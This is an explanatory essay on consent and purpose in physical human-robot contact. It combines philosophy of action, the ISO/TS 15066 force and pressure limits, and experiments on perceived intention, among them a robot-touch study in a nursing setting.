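# Same motion, different act: consent and purpose in physical human-robot contact

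## How can one movement be two different acts?

In physical human-robot contact, a robot presses on, holds, supports or moves part of a person's body. The contact can be accidental, as when a factory arm bumps into a worker, or intended, as with the robots engineers have built to massage a back, hold an ultrasound probe against an abdomen or help a patient up from a bed. People who write rules for these robots have to deal with a problem familiar to nurses, doctors and police officers, which is that the same movement can be different acts. Pressing on a stranger's belly may be an examination or an assault, and a firm grip on the arm may be help or unlawful restraint. People tell these acts apart by considering the condition of the person being touched, what that person has agreed to, who is touching them and why.

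### Four pairs of cases

In each of the following pairs, one contact is permissible and the other, on ordinary assumptions, is not. An observer who saw only the moving hands could not tell which was which.

A rescuer gives chest compressions to a person in cardiac arrest by pushing down hard and fast on the breastbone with the heel of one hand. This moves blood that the heart no longer moves. The same motion only hurts a person who is awake and whose heart is beating. Ribs may break in both cases, and neither person has consented, so the difference lies in the person's condition and what the pushing can therefore achieve.

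A massage therapist kneads the shoulders of a client who booked an hour, then does the same to a visitor in the waiting room. The visitor's muscles may be just as stiff and the therapist's aim just as kind, but only the client gave permission.

Abdominal palpation is pressing on the belly with the fingers to feel the organs and find tender spots. A qualified examiner can do it, and so can an impostor in a white coat who learned the hand movements from a video. The patient agrees both times, perhaps in the same words, but the acts differ in who is touching and why. The patient agreed to an examination, so that consent may not cover what the impostor does.

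A care worker catches the forearm of a resident who is slipping. An hour later, the worker takes hold of the same forearm as the resident heads for the front door. The resident wants the first grip, which prevents a fall, but not the second, which prevents them from leaving. The act can also change without the hand moving. If the resident regains balance and asks to go but the worker keeps holding on, the grip that prevented a fall now prevents the resident from leaving.

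No single fact explains the difference in all four pairs. Permission explains it for the massage but not for the compressions. A good purpose distinguishes the examiner from the impostor, but it doesn't make the unbooked massage less objectionable.

### One event under several descriptions

Philosophy of action, which studies the difference between doing something and having something happen to you, has a standard vocabulary for this. Much of it goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). Her simplest example is a man who is sawing a plank, sawing oak, sawing one of Smith's planks, making a squeaky noise and making sawdust. He may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it belongs to Smith, but sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same action.

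*Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching essay from God and the Good Life, reprints the more famous example at length. A man is pumping water into the drinking-water tank of a house, and someone has poisoned the source and told him so. The people in the house lead a state that is exterminating the Jews, and the poisoner hopes that better men will take over once they are dead. As the man pumps, his arm goes up and down, certain muscles contract, his shadow makes a sort of face on a rockery, and the pump clicks out a rhythm. All of these descriptions are true of him. Anscombe sorts them by asking "Why?", in the sense that asks for a reason. If asked why he is poisoning the household, he has an answer. If asked why he is beating out that rhythm, he may reply that he was not aware of doing so. His action is then intentional under the description "poisoning the household" but not under "beating out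 that rhythm".

The intentional descriptions also have an order. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*, the man moves his arm because he is operating the pump, and he operates the pump because he is pumping water to the house. The shadow on the rockery is not part of that series.

In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), Donald Davidson describes flipping a switch, turning on the light, illuminating the room and, without knowing it, alerting a prowler. He counts this as one action with four descriptions, and it was unintentional only under the description of alerting the prowler. He later concluded that "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*.

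A single touch can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* gives the example of Oedipus, who intentionally strikes a person and unintentionally strikes his father with the same blow. Similarly, a therapist who walks into the wrong room and massages whoever is lying there intentionally massages that person but unintentionally touches someone who never agreed to it. Anyone who bans an act type (a kind of act that a rule names, such as "assault", "restraint" or "medical examination") therefore has to decide whether the ban covers every act that fits the name or only acts that are intentional under that name.

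The pump and the light switch are each a single event with many descriptions, whereas each of the four pairs consists of two events that share their lowest descriptions ("pushing on a chest") but differ in their higher ones ("resuscitating", "assaulting"). An older entry on action in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example closer to the pairs, in which a person who moves her head may be indicating agreement or shaking an insect off her ear. In all these examples, the higher description is true because of facts outside the visible movement, such as the poison in the water, the prowler within sight of the window, or the heart that has stopped.

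Some words for acts include a purpose in their meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia's account of Anscombe lists "greeting", "hiring" and "sending for" among the concepts we would lack without a concept of intention. "Examining" and "punishing" seem to belong on the same list, which is one reason nobody can recognise an examination from the movement of the fingers alone.

None of this settles which description should govern the verdict. Arthur Ronald Miller, in a thesis on act-descriptions, points out that the same action may be criminal under one description and commendable under another. Imperial (2025), in *Rething Metaethics with G.E.M. Anscombe*, calls this the problem of relevant descriptions and argues that inquiry into the word "good" gets nowhere without an analysis of actions. For example, a single resuscitation can be described as pushing on a man's chest, breaking his rib and keeping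 him alive. It would violate a rule against breaking ribs but not a rule against assault.

People can agree on the physical facts and still dispute which description of an act to use. Anscombe held that contraceptive intercourse and intercourse timed for infertile days are different kinds of act, although a couple may have the same further aim in both. Bernard Williams and Michael Tanner replied in 1972 that she was picking the descriptions that gave her the result she wanted.

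### Goldman's rival count

Alvin Goldman, in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970), disagreed with Anscombe and Davidson about how to count acts. He held that to act is to exemplify a property, and that different properties make different acts. People sometimes flip a switch without turning on a light, so flipping the switch and turning on the light are different properties and therefore two acts, even when one finger movement does both. To explain how such acts are related, he said that a simple act, together with the circumstances, "generates" further acts. *Act individuation and basic acts* (2004), a set of University of Notre Dame seminar notes, lists four kinds of generation. The examples in the right-hand column apply them to touch.

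| Variety | What it takes | Goldman-style example | Example with touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | The first act has a certain effect | Flipping a switch, turning on the light | Pushing on a chest, circulating the blood |
| Conventional | A rule or custom makes one act count as another | Moving a chess piece, giving checkmate | Pressing an abdomen, conducting an examination |
| Simple | Some further fact holds | Jumping 18 feet, outjumping Jim, who managed 15 | Kneading shoulders, touching someone who has not agreed |
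| Augmentation | A fuller description of the first act | Running, running at a certain speed | Gripping an arm, gripping it for a minute |

According to the notes, a wave may fail to be a greeting, whatever the local custom, if the person waving only wants to distract someone or mock the way they wave. So the circumstances that turn one act into another may include the agent's state of mind.

Both views face objections. Goldman's principle implies that a man who pumps water at noon while smiling has performed at least three pumpings. Anscombe compared this to treating Dickens as two men, one who wrote *David Copperfield* and another who wrote *Bleak House*. The single-act view has trouble with the fact that a man kills by pulling a trigger but does not pull the trigger by killing, since nothing can stand in such a one-way relation to itself. Pulling the trigger also caused the gun to go off,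 and it sounds wrong to say that the killing caused this. Defenders of the single act answer that it sounds odd but is not false. Hornsby, in *Anomalousness*, offers a way of talking that accommodates part of each view: flipping the switch and turning on the light can be two different things that Mary does, while her doing the one is the same event as her doing the other.

Someone drafting a rule can leave the dispute open, because applying the rule requires knowing the same circumstances on either view. Suppose the rule forbids assault. If Anscombe and Davidson are right, it forbids every event that "assault" truly describes, and the circumstances make that description true. If Goldman is right, it forbids an act that certain movements generate in those circumstances. On Goldman's count, the impostor performs a harmless act (pressing an abdomen) and a wrongful one (sham examination) together,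 and the rule need only forbid the second. But to avoid the second, the impostor would still have to change the circumstances or not press the abdomen, just as Davidson could not flip his switch in that wired-up room without turning on the light.

### The same question for a robot

A robot's program contains nothing that corresponds to "assault" unless somebody puts it there. At each moment, the robot's *policy* maps what its cameras, joint sensors and microphones have registered to what its motors do next. Engineers may write a policy by hand or, as is now common, train it on examples. The *action space* is the set of commands that the policy can issue. For the robots relevant here, these commands are continuous quantities, such as the torque (turning force) at each joint or the target position of the hand. One command might be to apply 4 newton-metres at the elbow. The action space doesn't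 include "examine the patient", although a person may give the robot that instruction and the policy may turn it into a long series of torques.

*Context* means every fact about a contact other than the motion itself, including the person's condition, what they consented to, who is acting and for what purpose. *Consent* is a person's permission for a contact, which makes permissible what would otherwise wrong them. Its scope is limited to a certain body part, kind of contact, purpose, agent and period, so a client who booked a shoulder massage for three o'clock has not agreed to a stomach massage at five. *Purpose* is what a contact is meant to do, such as examine, treat, comfort or punish. A rule-writer can mostly set aside whether a robot can have purposes of its own, because the people who built it, deployed it or gave it the instruction had a purpose.

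"Same motion" needs more care than it has had so far, because with a robot it can mean three things:

- the same commands, when the policy sends identical signals to the motors;
- the same trajectory, when the hand follows the same path through space at the same speed;
- the same forces on the body, when the skin and what lies under it receive the same pushes, in the same places, for the same time.

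When a robot touches something soft, its commands alone do not determine its trajectory, and its trajectory alone does not determine the forces it applies. Suppose the robot's controller acts like a spring of stiffness K, pulling the robot's hand towards a target at depth d below the skin, and the body pushes back like a spring of stiffness B. The hand comes to rest at the depth x where the two forces balance, so K(d − x) = Bx. The depth is then x = Kd/(K + B), and the force on the body is F = Bx = KBd/(K + B). If the body is as stiff as the controller, the hand sinks halfway to its target. If the person tenses up and becomes twice as stiff, the same command moves the hand only a third of the way, and the force rises by a third. To return the hand to the halfway point, the robot would have to press twice as hard as it did at first. Real tissue is more complicated than a spring, but the same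 conclusions apply.

The four pairs match to different degrees. Palpation comes closest to matching in all three senses, because the impostor's victim believes the examination is real and lies as still as any other patient. The massage pair can match as well if the visitor freezes and does not pull away. The compressions could easily involve the same commands, but they are less likely to involve the same forces, since a conscious person will brace and struggle. The grip pair matches least well, because a falling person drags down on the hand while a departing one pulls towards the door. "The same grip" may therefore mean little more than the same command to close the fingers and hold.

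A rule could try to exploit such mismatches, for instance by limiting force. When a pair matches in all three senses, the two acts differ only in context. The rule-writer can then choose between two kinds of rule. A *pure action constraint* forbids a fixed set of actions whatever the context. A *context-reading constraint* forbids a set that changes with the observed state, with what has happened so far, or with an estimate of facts that the robot cannot observe directly. Pure action constraints appeal to engineers because a robot can check a command against a fixed list without understanding anything about the person in front of it. Can anyone write a ban on assault, or on unlawful restraint, as a pure action constraint?

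## Do limits on force and motion separate permitted from prohibited contact?

Factories already limit how hard a robot may press on the people working beside it. An engineer can check with an instrument that a robot stays within this limit, without knowing who the person is or what they agreed to. If prohibited contact were always more forceful than permitted contact, the same kind of limit would also prevent assault and unlawful restraint.

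### How the limits work

The best-known limits come from ISO/TS 15066, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016 as a technical specification for industrial robots. ISO distinguishes two kinds of contact. In *quasi-static* contact, the robot can clamp a body part against something else, as when it pins a hand to a bench. In *transient* contact, the body part is free to recoil, as when a moving arm bumps a shoulder.

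The German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, commissioned much of the research. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) prints the limits that ISO adopted, with a force limit for each region of the body and a pressure limit for each of 29 points. A force of 10 newtons (N) is roughly the weight of 1 kg. The regions that matter most for the four pairs of cases are these:

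| Body region | Clamping force (N) | Peak clamping pressure (N/cm²) | Free-contact force (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 140 | 120 at the breastbone, 170 at the pectoral muscle | 280 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 140 | 220 |
| Back and shoulders | 210 | 160 at the shoulder joint, 210 at the lower spine | 420 |
| Forearms and wrists | 160 | 180 to 190 | 320 |
| Face | 65 | 110 | No higher limit |

Everywhere except the skull, forehead and face, the limits for free contact are twice those for clamping. The robot must stay below both the force and pressure limits because they address different dangers. A sharp corner can hurt with very little force, while a broad padded surface can strain deeper tissue or knock a worker over with little pressure at any one point.

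To test a robot, an engineer drives it into a measuring instrument that has a spring and padding in place of flesh. The spring has a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre for the chest and 10 for the abdomen. If the reading is too high, the engineer lowers the robot's speed or force, or redesigns the tool with padding and larger surfaces. DGUV also wants designers to limit where the arm can move so that it stays away from heads and necks, and to make sure that a trapped person can always get free.

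Even this rule depends on more than what the robot does. A push of 200 N to the chest is within the limit if the worker can step back, but far above it if the worker is standing against a wall. The robot may send the same commands to its motors in both cases. Designers usually arrange the workplace so that the robot cannot trap anyone against a wall, which means the robot does not need to detect walls.

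### Where the numbers come from

Researchers at the University of Mainz derived the pressure limits from experiments with 100 volunteers. They pressed a small angular plunger against each point on the body until the pressure began to hurt. DGUV's limits are the third quartile of the results, the pressure at which three quarters of the volunteers had begun to feel pain, so a robot that obeys the rule may still hurt people.

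The force limits have a weaker basis. Researchers at DGUV's own institute surveyed 180 literature sources instead of testing volunteers, and chose values below the lowest grade of the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which doctors use to rank injuries. The pressure limits therefore mark the onset of pain and the force limits the onset of injury. Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German institute for factory research, described most of the 2016 limits as provisional.

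In later studies, Fraunhofer IFF tested more than 100 people, using a pendulum for impacts and a hand-cranked plunger for clamping. Each volunteer held a switch that released the plunger, and used it as soon as the clamping began to hurt. For clamping by a blunt surface, the engineers proposed limits of 80 N at the breastbone, 60 N at the abdomen and 100 N at the forearm muscle, compared with 140, 110 and 160 N in the 2016 figures. None of the volunteers suffered even a slight injury. Other tests suggest that bruising and swelling start at about three times the force that first causes pain, so limits based on pain leave a wide margin before injury.

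The engineers who ran these tests deliberately hurt people thousands of times, which was permissible because the volunteers had agreed to it and could stop the plunger at any moment. The engineers tested the pectoral muscle on men but left it out of the tests on women, out of respect for personal boundaries. The tests on men used the same equipment and the same slow increase in force, so force does not explain the exclusion.

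### Which contacts the limits were written for

According to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, the limits are meant to keep the effects of collisions low and tolerable, because nobody can rule out collisions when people and robots share a workspace. Fraunhofer IFF's *Biomechanical Thresholds from Other Applications (KAN Study)* adds that a risk assessment must distinguish a collision from contact that somebody wants, although the load should stay within a safe limit in both.

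ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the second edition of the standard ISO 10218-2, took over most of the requirements of the 2016 specification ISO/TS 15066. It sets out the limits in an "informative" annex, so they are guidance, not requirements. The corresponding annex in the 2016 specification had the same status, according to its table of contents at DIN, the German standards body. The 2016 values are still in use. The Danish Technological Institute's *Pressure and force measurement of machines, robots, and mobile robots*, for example, describes a service that uses them to test applications under the 2025 standard. Work on a successor to the 2016 specification, devoted to biomechanical thresholds, began in June 2025, according to DIN's *Collaborative Safety*.

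The 2025 standard also drops the term "collaborative robot". ISO's reason is that nobody can certify a robot arm by itself as safe to work beside people, because its safety depends on the tool, the workpiece and the task. An arm that is harmless with a sponge is dangerous with a knife, even if it moves in the same way. The standard thus already treats context as essential, but only where it affects physical injury.

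The standard protects working adults in places that the public cannot freely enter. ISO excludes medical uses, healthcare, law enforcement, service robots open to the public, and machines that lift or transport people. Robots that performed the contacts in the four pairs would fall under at least one of these exclusions. However, ISO said in 2016 that its safety principles could be useful in other areas of robotics, and an engineer building a care robot might well start from the published numbers.

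### Resuscitation against the chest limit

If that engineer treated the limits as a general rule about touching people, they would prohibit the average chest compression. During the resuscitation of 91 adults whose hearts had stopped outside hospital, a pad on the breastbone recorded how hard the rescuers pushed and how far the chest moved. The mean force was 30.3 kg, or about 297 N, and the mean depth was 42 mm. The clamping limit of 140 N applies because the patient lies on a firm surface. The mean force was more than twice that limit, and it also exceeded the 280 N limit for free contact.

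Guidelines for adults now recommend compressions of 5 to 6 cm, deeper than these patients received. A later estimate of the force needed to reach 5.1 cm is about 500 N, more than three times the clamping limit. Scaling force in proportion to depth would give about 360 N, but the relation is not linear. If the chest behaved like a simple spring, a robot that stopped at 140 N would push it down by only about 2 cm.

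The pressure limit leads to the opposite conclusion. If the heel of a hand covers 30 square centimetres, a push of 297 N produces an average pressure of about 10 N/cm², far below the 120 N/cm² allowed at the breastbone. The pressure under the bony part of the hand is higher, but it would have to be about twelve times the average to reach the limit.

A defender of the force limit could correctly reply that chest compressions are dangerous and that the limit detects the danger. *Defining Chest Compression Components* (Smith, Clancy and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the evidence for the International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation. Among 170 patients resuscitated in hospital, compressions injured 28% of those who received a mean compression depth under 50 mm, 27% of those between 50 and 60 mm, and 49% of those above 60 mm. The difference between the groups narrowly missed the usual threshold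 for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

Pushing too gently can also harm the patient. In the largest of the studies that Smith and colleagues compared, with 9,316 patients, the odds of surviving to leave hospital were about 31% lower when compressions were shallower than 38 mm than when they were deeper than 51 mm. Three smaller studies found no such difference, and all four were observational, so patients who received shallow compressions may have differed in other ways. Still, compressions must be hard enough to move blood to help the patient. The guidelines accept a substantial risk of injury because the patient will otherwise die, a reason that does not apply to someone who is awake and well.

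### Massage, palpation and a caught arm

Massage and palpation can be much gentler, and then the limits have the opposite fault: they allow both the permitted and the prohibited contact. A therapist can lean on a client's back with the weight of 21 kg before reaching the limit of 210 N. Pressing on a belly with the weight of 2 kg takes about 20 N, less than a fifth of the limit for the abdomen. At these forces, neither limit protects the visitor who never booked a massage or the impostor's patient.

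The limits also don't reliably protect patients. An examiner presses on the abdomen partly to find out where it hurts, and an inflamed abdomen may hurt at a very light touch. The Fraunhofer engineers tested only people of working age and excluded anyone whose medical condition could cause complications or bias the results. A robot could therefore stay well below 110 N and still cause a sick person severe pain. That might be acceptable in an examination the patient has agreed to, but a robot can't determine when to stop from the force limit alone.

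Suppose a care worker grips the forearm of a 70 kg resident who is slipping, and the worker's hand takes a quarter of the resident's weight. Holding the resident steady takes a pull of about 172 N. If the resident has already dropped by a height *h* and the worker stops them over a further distance *s*, the hand must also absorb the energy of the fall, and the average pull becomes 172 × (1 + *h*/*s*) N. With *h* and *s* both at 10 cm, that is about 343 N.

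A robot with two opposing pads has to squeeze the forearm to transmit this pull through friction. If the coefficient of friction is 0.5, each pad must squeeze as hard as the arm pulls. Even the steady hold would then exceed the 160 N limit, and stopping a fall already under way would take more than twice the permitted force. But a pull of 50 N may be enough to stop a frail resident who is heading for the front door, so a robot that stays within the limit could keep residents from leaving even though it couldn't catch them when they fall.

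The table below lists the cases together. The first force comes from measurements on patients, and the second is the later estimate. The others are round figures or results of the calculations above. Real forces will vary with the person and the technique.

| Contact | Force (N) | Clamping limit (N) | What the limit does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest compressions, mean depth 42 mm | 297 | 140 | Forbids resuscitation and the matching assault |
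| Chest compressions, depth 5.1 cm | about 500 | 140 | Forbids both |
| Massage, leaning on the back with the weight of 10 kg | 98 | 210 | Allows it with or without permission |
| Palpation with the weight of 2 kg | 20 | 110 | Allows the examiner and the impostor |
| Catching a slipping resident by the forearm | 172 or more | 160 | Forbids the help |
| Holding a resident back from the door by the forearm | 50 | 160 | Allows the restraint |
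| Unwanted stroke of the cheek | 1 | 65 | Allows it |

### Wrongs below every limit

Stroking someone's cheek with a force of 1 N does no physical damage. If the person has made it clear that they don't want to be touched, it is still wrong, and in many countries it can be battery. The touch may frighten or humiliate them, but it can be wrong without doing either. Someone who strokes a sleeping stranger's face wrongs them even if they never wake up. DGUV lists psychological harm among the particular hazards of working beside a robot, but gives no limit for it.

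Lowering the limits would not solve the problem, because no single ceiling on force can allow every permitted contact with the chest and forbid every prohibited one. The ceiling would have to be at least 297 N to allow the average chest compression, but below 1 N to forbid an unwanted stroke across the breastbone.

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft technical report numbered ISO/DTR 21260, is a useful test because it is stricter and covers intentional as well as accidental contact. For sustained contact, it proposes a limit of 22 N if the contact can happen any number of times, and 43 N if it can happen to the same person at most once a day. The 22 N limit would rule out much ordinary massage but still allow the stroke. ISO has not published the report and has referred the draft back to committee.

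The once-a-day condition is unusual because it cannot be checked from the robot's present command alone. Meeting it requires either a workplace designed to prevent a second contact or a record of whether the robot has already touched the person that day. The draft also has a clause on contact to lift or move a person, so its drafters evidently considered more than collisions. But its limits concern pain and slight injury, not whether the person wants to be moved.

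More detailed limits on motion also fail to separate permitted from prohibited contact. To allow resuscitation, an engineer could let the robot exceed the 140 N chest limit if it presses on the breastbone 100 to 120 times a minute, to a depth of 5 to 6 cm. This would permit proper compressions and rule out many other ways of hitting someone in the chest. But it would also permit the same compressions on a healthy person who is shouting at the robot to stop. Describing the motion more exactly wouldn't exclude this assault, because its motion is the same as that of a good resuscitation.

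Force limits are good at limiting the injury from contact that nobody intended, even when the robot is wrong about everything else. A massage robot that mistakes a visitor for its client will wrong the visitor, but if it stays below a sensible limit it probably won't injure them. The limit doesn't depend on the robot recognising a face or understanding a refusal, and engineers can test it before anyone comes near the machine. These are good reasons to keep such limits on robots that touch people on purpose, at levels that suit their task, even though another rule is needed to determine whether the robot may touch the person at all.

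### Machines that press on purpose

Manufacturers already sell machines that massage people, bend patients' joints in rehabilitation and perform chest compressions, and these machines have their own standards. IEC 60335-2-32, part of the international safety standard for household electrical appliances, covers home massage appliances. IEC 80601-2-78, one of the standards for medical electrical equipment, covers rehabilitation robots. ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, including some that physically support a person's movement.

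The rules for medical machines centre on *intended use*. The manufacturer must declare what the device is for, which patients it suits and who may operate it. Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, the label, instructions and advertising all count as part of this declaration. The manufacturer must then show that the benefits outweigh the remaining risks when the device is used as declared. A force that would be unacceptable in a factory can pass this test. To loosen a stiff knee, for example, a rehabilitation robot may have to push it further than is comfortable.

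Intended use thus covers much of the context that a force limit leaves out, such as the patient's condition and the purpose of the contact, but it is set out in a document written for people. A mechanical compression device has a piston that pushes on the breastbone in place of a rescuer's hands, and under its instructions it is only for patients in cardiac arrest. The rescuer checks that the patient is unresponsive and not breathing normally, positions the piston and presses the start button. The machine doesn't repeat the check, so if the rescuer is mistaken and the heart is still beating, the piston will push just as hard.

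## What have experiments with matched movements shown about purpose?

The movement of a compression device does not reveal the purpose of the person who started it, but the movement of a human hand might. If people who mean harm move even slightly differently from people who mean to help, the four pairs of cases do not match, and a rule about movement could in principle tell them apart. Psychologists have looked for such differences in how people reach for and grasp things. Robotics researchers have instead kept the movement the same and changed what people believe it is for.

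### Dr Jekyll, Mr Hyde and the scalpel

The standard example comes from *The motor theory of social cognition*, a critique by Jacob and the neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod (2005). Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde each take a scalpel to a human body with identical hand movements, Jekyll to cure a patient and Hyde to inflict pain. Dr Watson watches both and has to work out which is which.

The critique is aimed at a theory about mirror neurons, brain cells first found in macaque monkeys that are active both when a monkey does something and when it sees someone else do it. Some researchers concluded that we understand other people by simulating their movements in our own motor system. But if Watson simulates two identical movements, he gets the same answer both times. Jacob argues that such simulation is neither sufficient nor necessary for knowing what another person has in mind. Watson would do better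 to find out whether the patient is ill and has had an anaesthetic, which he can't tell from the movement of the surgeon's hand.

In *Intentions in the brain*, Ansuini, Cavallo and colleagues (2015) argue that a person's intention affects how they plan a movement, which leaves small traces in how it unfolds. Their opponents hold that one movement can serve many intentions, so an observer who sees a man suddenly wave his arm in the street has to look for a taxi to tell whether he is hailing one or swatting a wasp. Ansuini and colleagues go as far as to suggest that Watson could recognise Hyde from the way he reaches for the scalpel, even in an operating theatre.

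### Intentions in reaching and grasping

Most of the reviewed experiments keep the object and setting the same and change only what the person means to do next. In a 2008 experiment, participants reached for a bottle to pour from it, move it, throw it or pass it to someone. They extended their middle and ring fingers further when they were about to pour than in the other three cases. In another experiment, people placed their thumb and index finger higher on the bottle if they meant to pour than if they meant to lift it. A second person's presence also affects the movement. Participants opened their fingers wider and closed them more slowly when they were going to hand an object to somebody than when they were only going to move it.

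In 2011, Luisa Sartori and colleagues tested whether observers can use these differences. They showed clips of people grasping an object to cooperate with a partner, to compete against an opponent or to act alone. Observers could tell the three apart without any information about the setting, and did about as well when they could see only the arm and forearm. Valeria Manera and colleagues showed the hand as only three moving points of light, on the wrist, thumb and index finger, and observers could still distinguish social movements from individual ones.

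Katherine Naish and colleagues got a less encouraging result in 2013. They varied how much of a movement people saw before guessing whether the actor would eat an object or put it down. To guess correctly, people needed to see at least part of what happened after the hand had closed on the object. Ansuini and colleagues object that Naish's team did not measure the movements when choosing the videos, so the earlier part may have contained no difference to see. The objection is fair, but Sartori's team measured the movements first and then picked clips representative of each intention. Their experiment shows that people can see a difference in clips chosen to represent it. Naish's clips were not selected this way and are closer to what a bystander sees.

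Recordings from monkeys leave a similar doubt. Some of a monkey's mirror neurons respond differently depending on whether it watches someone grasp food to eat it or to put it in a container. But the container was in view only in the second case, so the monkey could have predicted the outcome from the container rather than from the hand.

Even if the effect is real, it may not extend to Jekyll and Hyde. The usual explanation is that people plan an action as a whole chain, so a hand about to pour takes a position suited to pouring. Pouring and throwing require different movements after the grasp, but if Jekyll and Hyde make the same cut, the whole chain is the same. Cooperating and competing are a closer comparison, since they differ in the person's attitude to someone else. Still, the participants were not trying to hurt anybody and had no reason to hide what they were doing, unlike the impostor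 who palpates a patient's abdomen and has practised moving like an examiner.

How often observers are right also matters. Someone who guesses between two intentions and is right 60% of the time beats chance, and a few hundred trials are enough to show it statistically, but they are still wrong four times in ten. Even much higher accuracy might not be enough. Suppose one examiner in a thousand is an impostor, and a camera system classifies 90% of impostors and 90% of genuine examiners correctly. Among a thousand examiners, it would probably flag the impostor, along with about 100 of the 999 genuine ones, so fewer than one in a hundred of the people it flagged would be impostors. Stopping everyone it flagged would prevent many legitimate examinations.

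### A robot that replays a recording

When a person moves, the same nervous system holds the intention and plans the movement, so the intention can leave traces in the movement. With a robot, the intention may belong to someone who has no part in planning the movement. Suppose an engineer records a doctor's hand during an examination and stores the path as a list of joint positions for a robot. If an impostor then starts the robot, it repeats the doctor's movement. An observer who was good at reading hand movements might detect a medical intention in it, but that intention would be the one the doctor had during the recording.

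If a learned policy takes the instruction as an input, "clean the arm" and "comfort the patient" may produce different movements, because the people who demonstrated the two tasks moved differently. An observer might then be able to work out which instruction the robot received, but not why someone gave it. For example, someone who wants an examination as a pretext for touching another person will tell the robot to examine that person, just as someone who wants a real examination would.

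Because a robot can make the same movement for different purposes, its purpose is hard to infer from its movements, but experimenters can vary the purpose while keeping the movement the same. A robot can run the same program whether it is stroking a patient's arm to clean it or to comfort the patient, whereas a human nurse may stroke differently in each case without noticing.

### One movement with two explanations

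Chen, King and colleagues (2013), in *An Investigation of Responses to Robot-Initiated Touch in a Nursing Context*, used a robot in this way. They borrowed a distinction from nursing research. *Instrumental touch* is contact needed for a task, such as dressing a wound, while *affective touch* is not needed for a task and is meant to comfort someone or express a feeling. In a study of 165 encounters between nurses and patients, observers saw instrumental touch in 78% and affective touch in 42%. Other research had suggested that patients were more comfortable with instrumental touch, so the team predicted people would prefer it from a robot too.

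Their robot, Cody, had two arms on a wheeled base and a flat, spatula-like hand covered with a piece of towel. Each participant lay on a hospital bed in a simulated ward with one forearm between strips of tape. Cody lowered its hand until a sensor in the wrist registered 2 newtons, wiped about 14 cm along the forearm and back, and withdrew. A controller was designed to keep the force between 1 and 3 N during the wiping. The mean force was 2.44 N, less than 2% of the factory clamping limit for a forearm, with a standard deviation of 0.18 N between participants. The movement was therefore closely matched across participants in both path and force, although the controller adjusted its commands to each arm.

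The only planned differences were in what the robot said and when. It told half of the 56 participants, "I am going to rub your arm. I am going to clean you." It told the other half, "Everything will be all right, you are doing well." For each message, half of the participants heard it before the touch and half after, with the verbs in the cleaning version changed to match, making four groups of 14. Everyone also heard that the doctor would be along shortly.

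Participants then rated their emotional state and how much they agreed with a series of statements, on a scale from 1 to 7. Ten of the 28 people in the comforting groups agreed that they would have preferred the robot not to touch their arm, compared with one of the 28 in the cleaning groups. On average, participants rated the necessity of the touch 4.8 for cleaning and 2.9 for comforting.

The next table gives the main effect sizes as partial eta squared, the share of the variation in the answers that one factor explains after setting aside what the other factor explains. By a common convention, 0.06 is a medium effect and 0.14 is a large one.

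| Measure | Effect of stated purpose | Effect of speaking first |
|---|---|---|
| Would have preferred no touch | Higher for comforting (0.15) | Higher (0.11) |
| Touch was necessary | Higher for cleaning (0.26) | No significant effect |
| Emotional arousal | Higher for comforting (0.10) | Higher (0.17) |
| Enjoyed the touch | Higher for cleaning (0.08) | No significant effect |
| Would let the robot touch again | Higher for cleaning (0.12) | No significant effect |
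| Positive feelings | No significant effect | Lower (0.09) |

Researchers who test many measures at once will find some differences by chance, so Chen and colleagues also applied a stricter threshold. Only the first two effects of purpose passed it, as did the effect of speaking first on arousal. All nine measures that the team had chosen to test the effect of purpose moved in the predicted direction, but four of the changes were not significant. The reactions did not amount to general hostility, since all 56 participants let the robot touch them again when the experimenters repeated the procedure, although their positive feelings fell.

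The experiment shows that what people are told about a touch can change how they judge it, even when the touch stays the same. It is less clear that purpose alone was responsible. "I have cleaned you" explains why a robot has just rubbed a towel along someone's arm, but "everything will be all right" doesn't. People in the comforting groups reported somewhat more confusion about the touch, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.08). They may have disliked the touch because it seemed unexplained, not because it was meant to comfort them. The comforting words also didn't make people feel more reassured than the cleaning words did (3.5 for comforting and 3.6 for cleaning).

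Half of the participants heard the explanation only after the contact ended. For them, the stated purpose could not have influenced what they felt during the seven seconds of wiping, so it must have affected how they judged the touch afterwards. The team found no sign that purpose mattered more to people who heard it in advance, though groups of 14 are too small to rule this out.

Skin conductance, which rises when arousal makes people sweat, did not show an effect of purpose either. It rose during the wiping in all four groups. Among people who had heard the robot speak first, the rise was 0.36 for comforting and 0.28 for cleaning, on a scale from each person's lowest reading to their highest. With usable recordings from only ten people in each group, this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34).

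The participants were also unusual patients. They were aged 18 to 29, nearly nine in ten were engineering students, and none needed washing or comforting. The team left six other volunteers out of the analysis because they had misunderstood what the robot said or why it touched them. Excluding them makes sense in a test of perceived purpose, but about one volunteer in ten did not grasp the purpose even in a quiet room with one robot and nothing else to attend to.

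### The warning that people liked less

People responded worse on nine of the eleven relevant measures when the robot spoke before touching them, although Chen and colleagues had expected them to respond better. People who heard the robot first were more aroused, had fewer positive feelings and were more inclined to wish it had not touched them.

One possible reason is that the voice startled them. They had been lying in silence for two minutes, and one of them described the voice as "thundering". Skin conductance recordings fit this explanation. Skin conductance always jumped at the robot's first action, by a similar amount whether the robot spoke or reached out, and it rose much less when speech or reaching came later. Seeing the arm approach slowly may therefore have served as a warning by itself, without the shock of a sudden voice.

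In the comforting groups, the "warning" was hardly a warning, since it didn't mention touch. A person who hears that everything will be all right and then sees a mechanical arm coming towards them may well feel worse than if the robot had said nothing. The participants' suggestions don't support silence either, since fifteen of the 56 said they would have liked a warning, and eleven of those fifteen had not had one.

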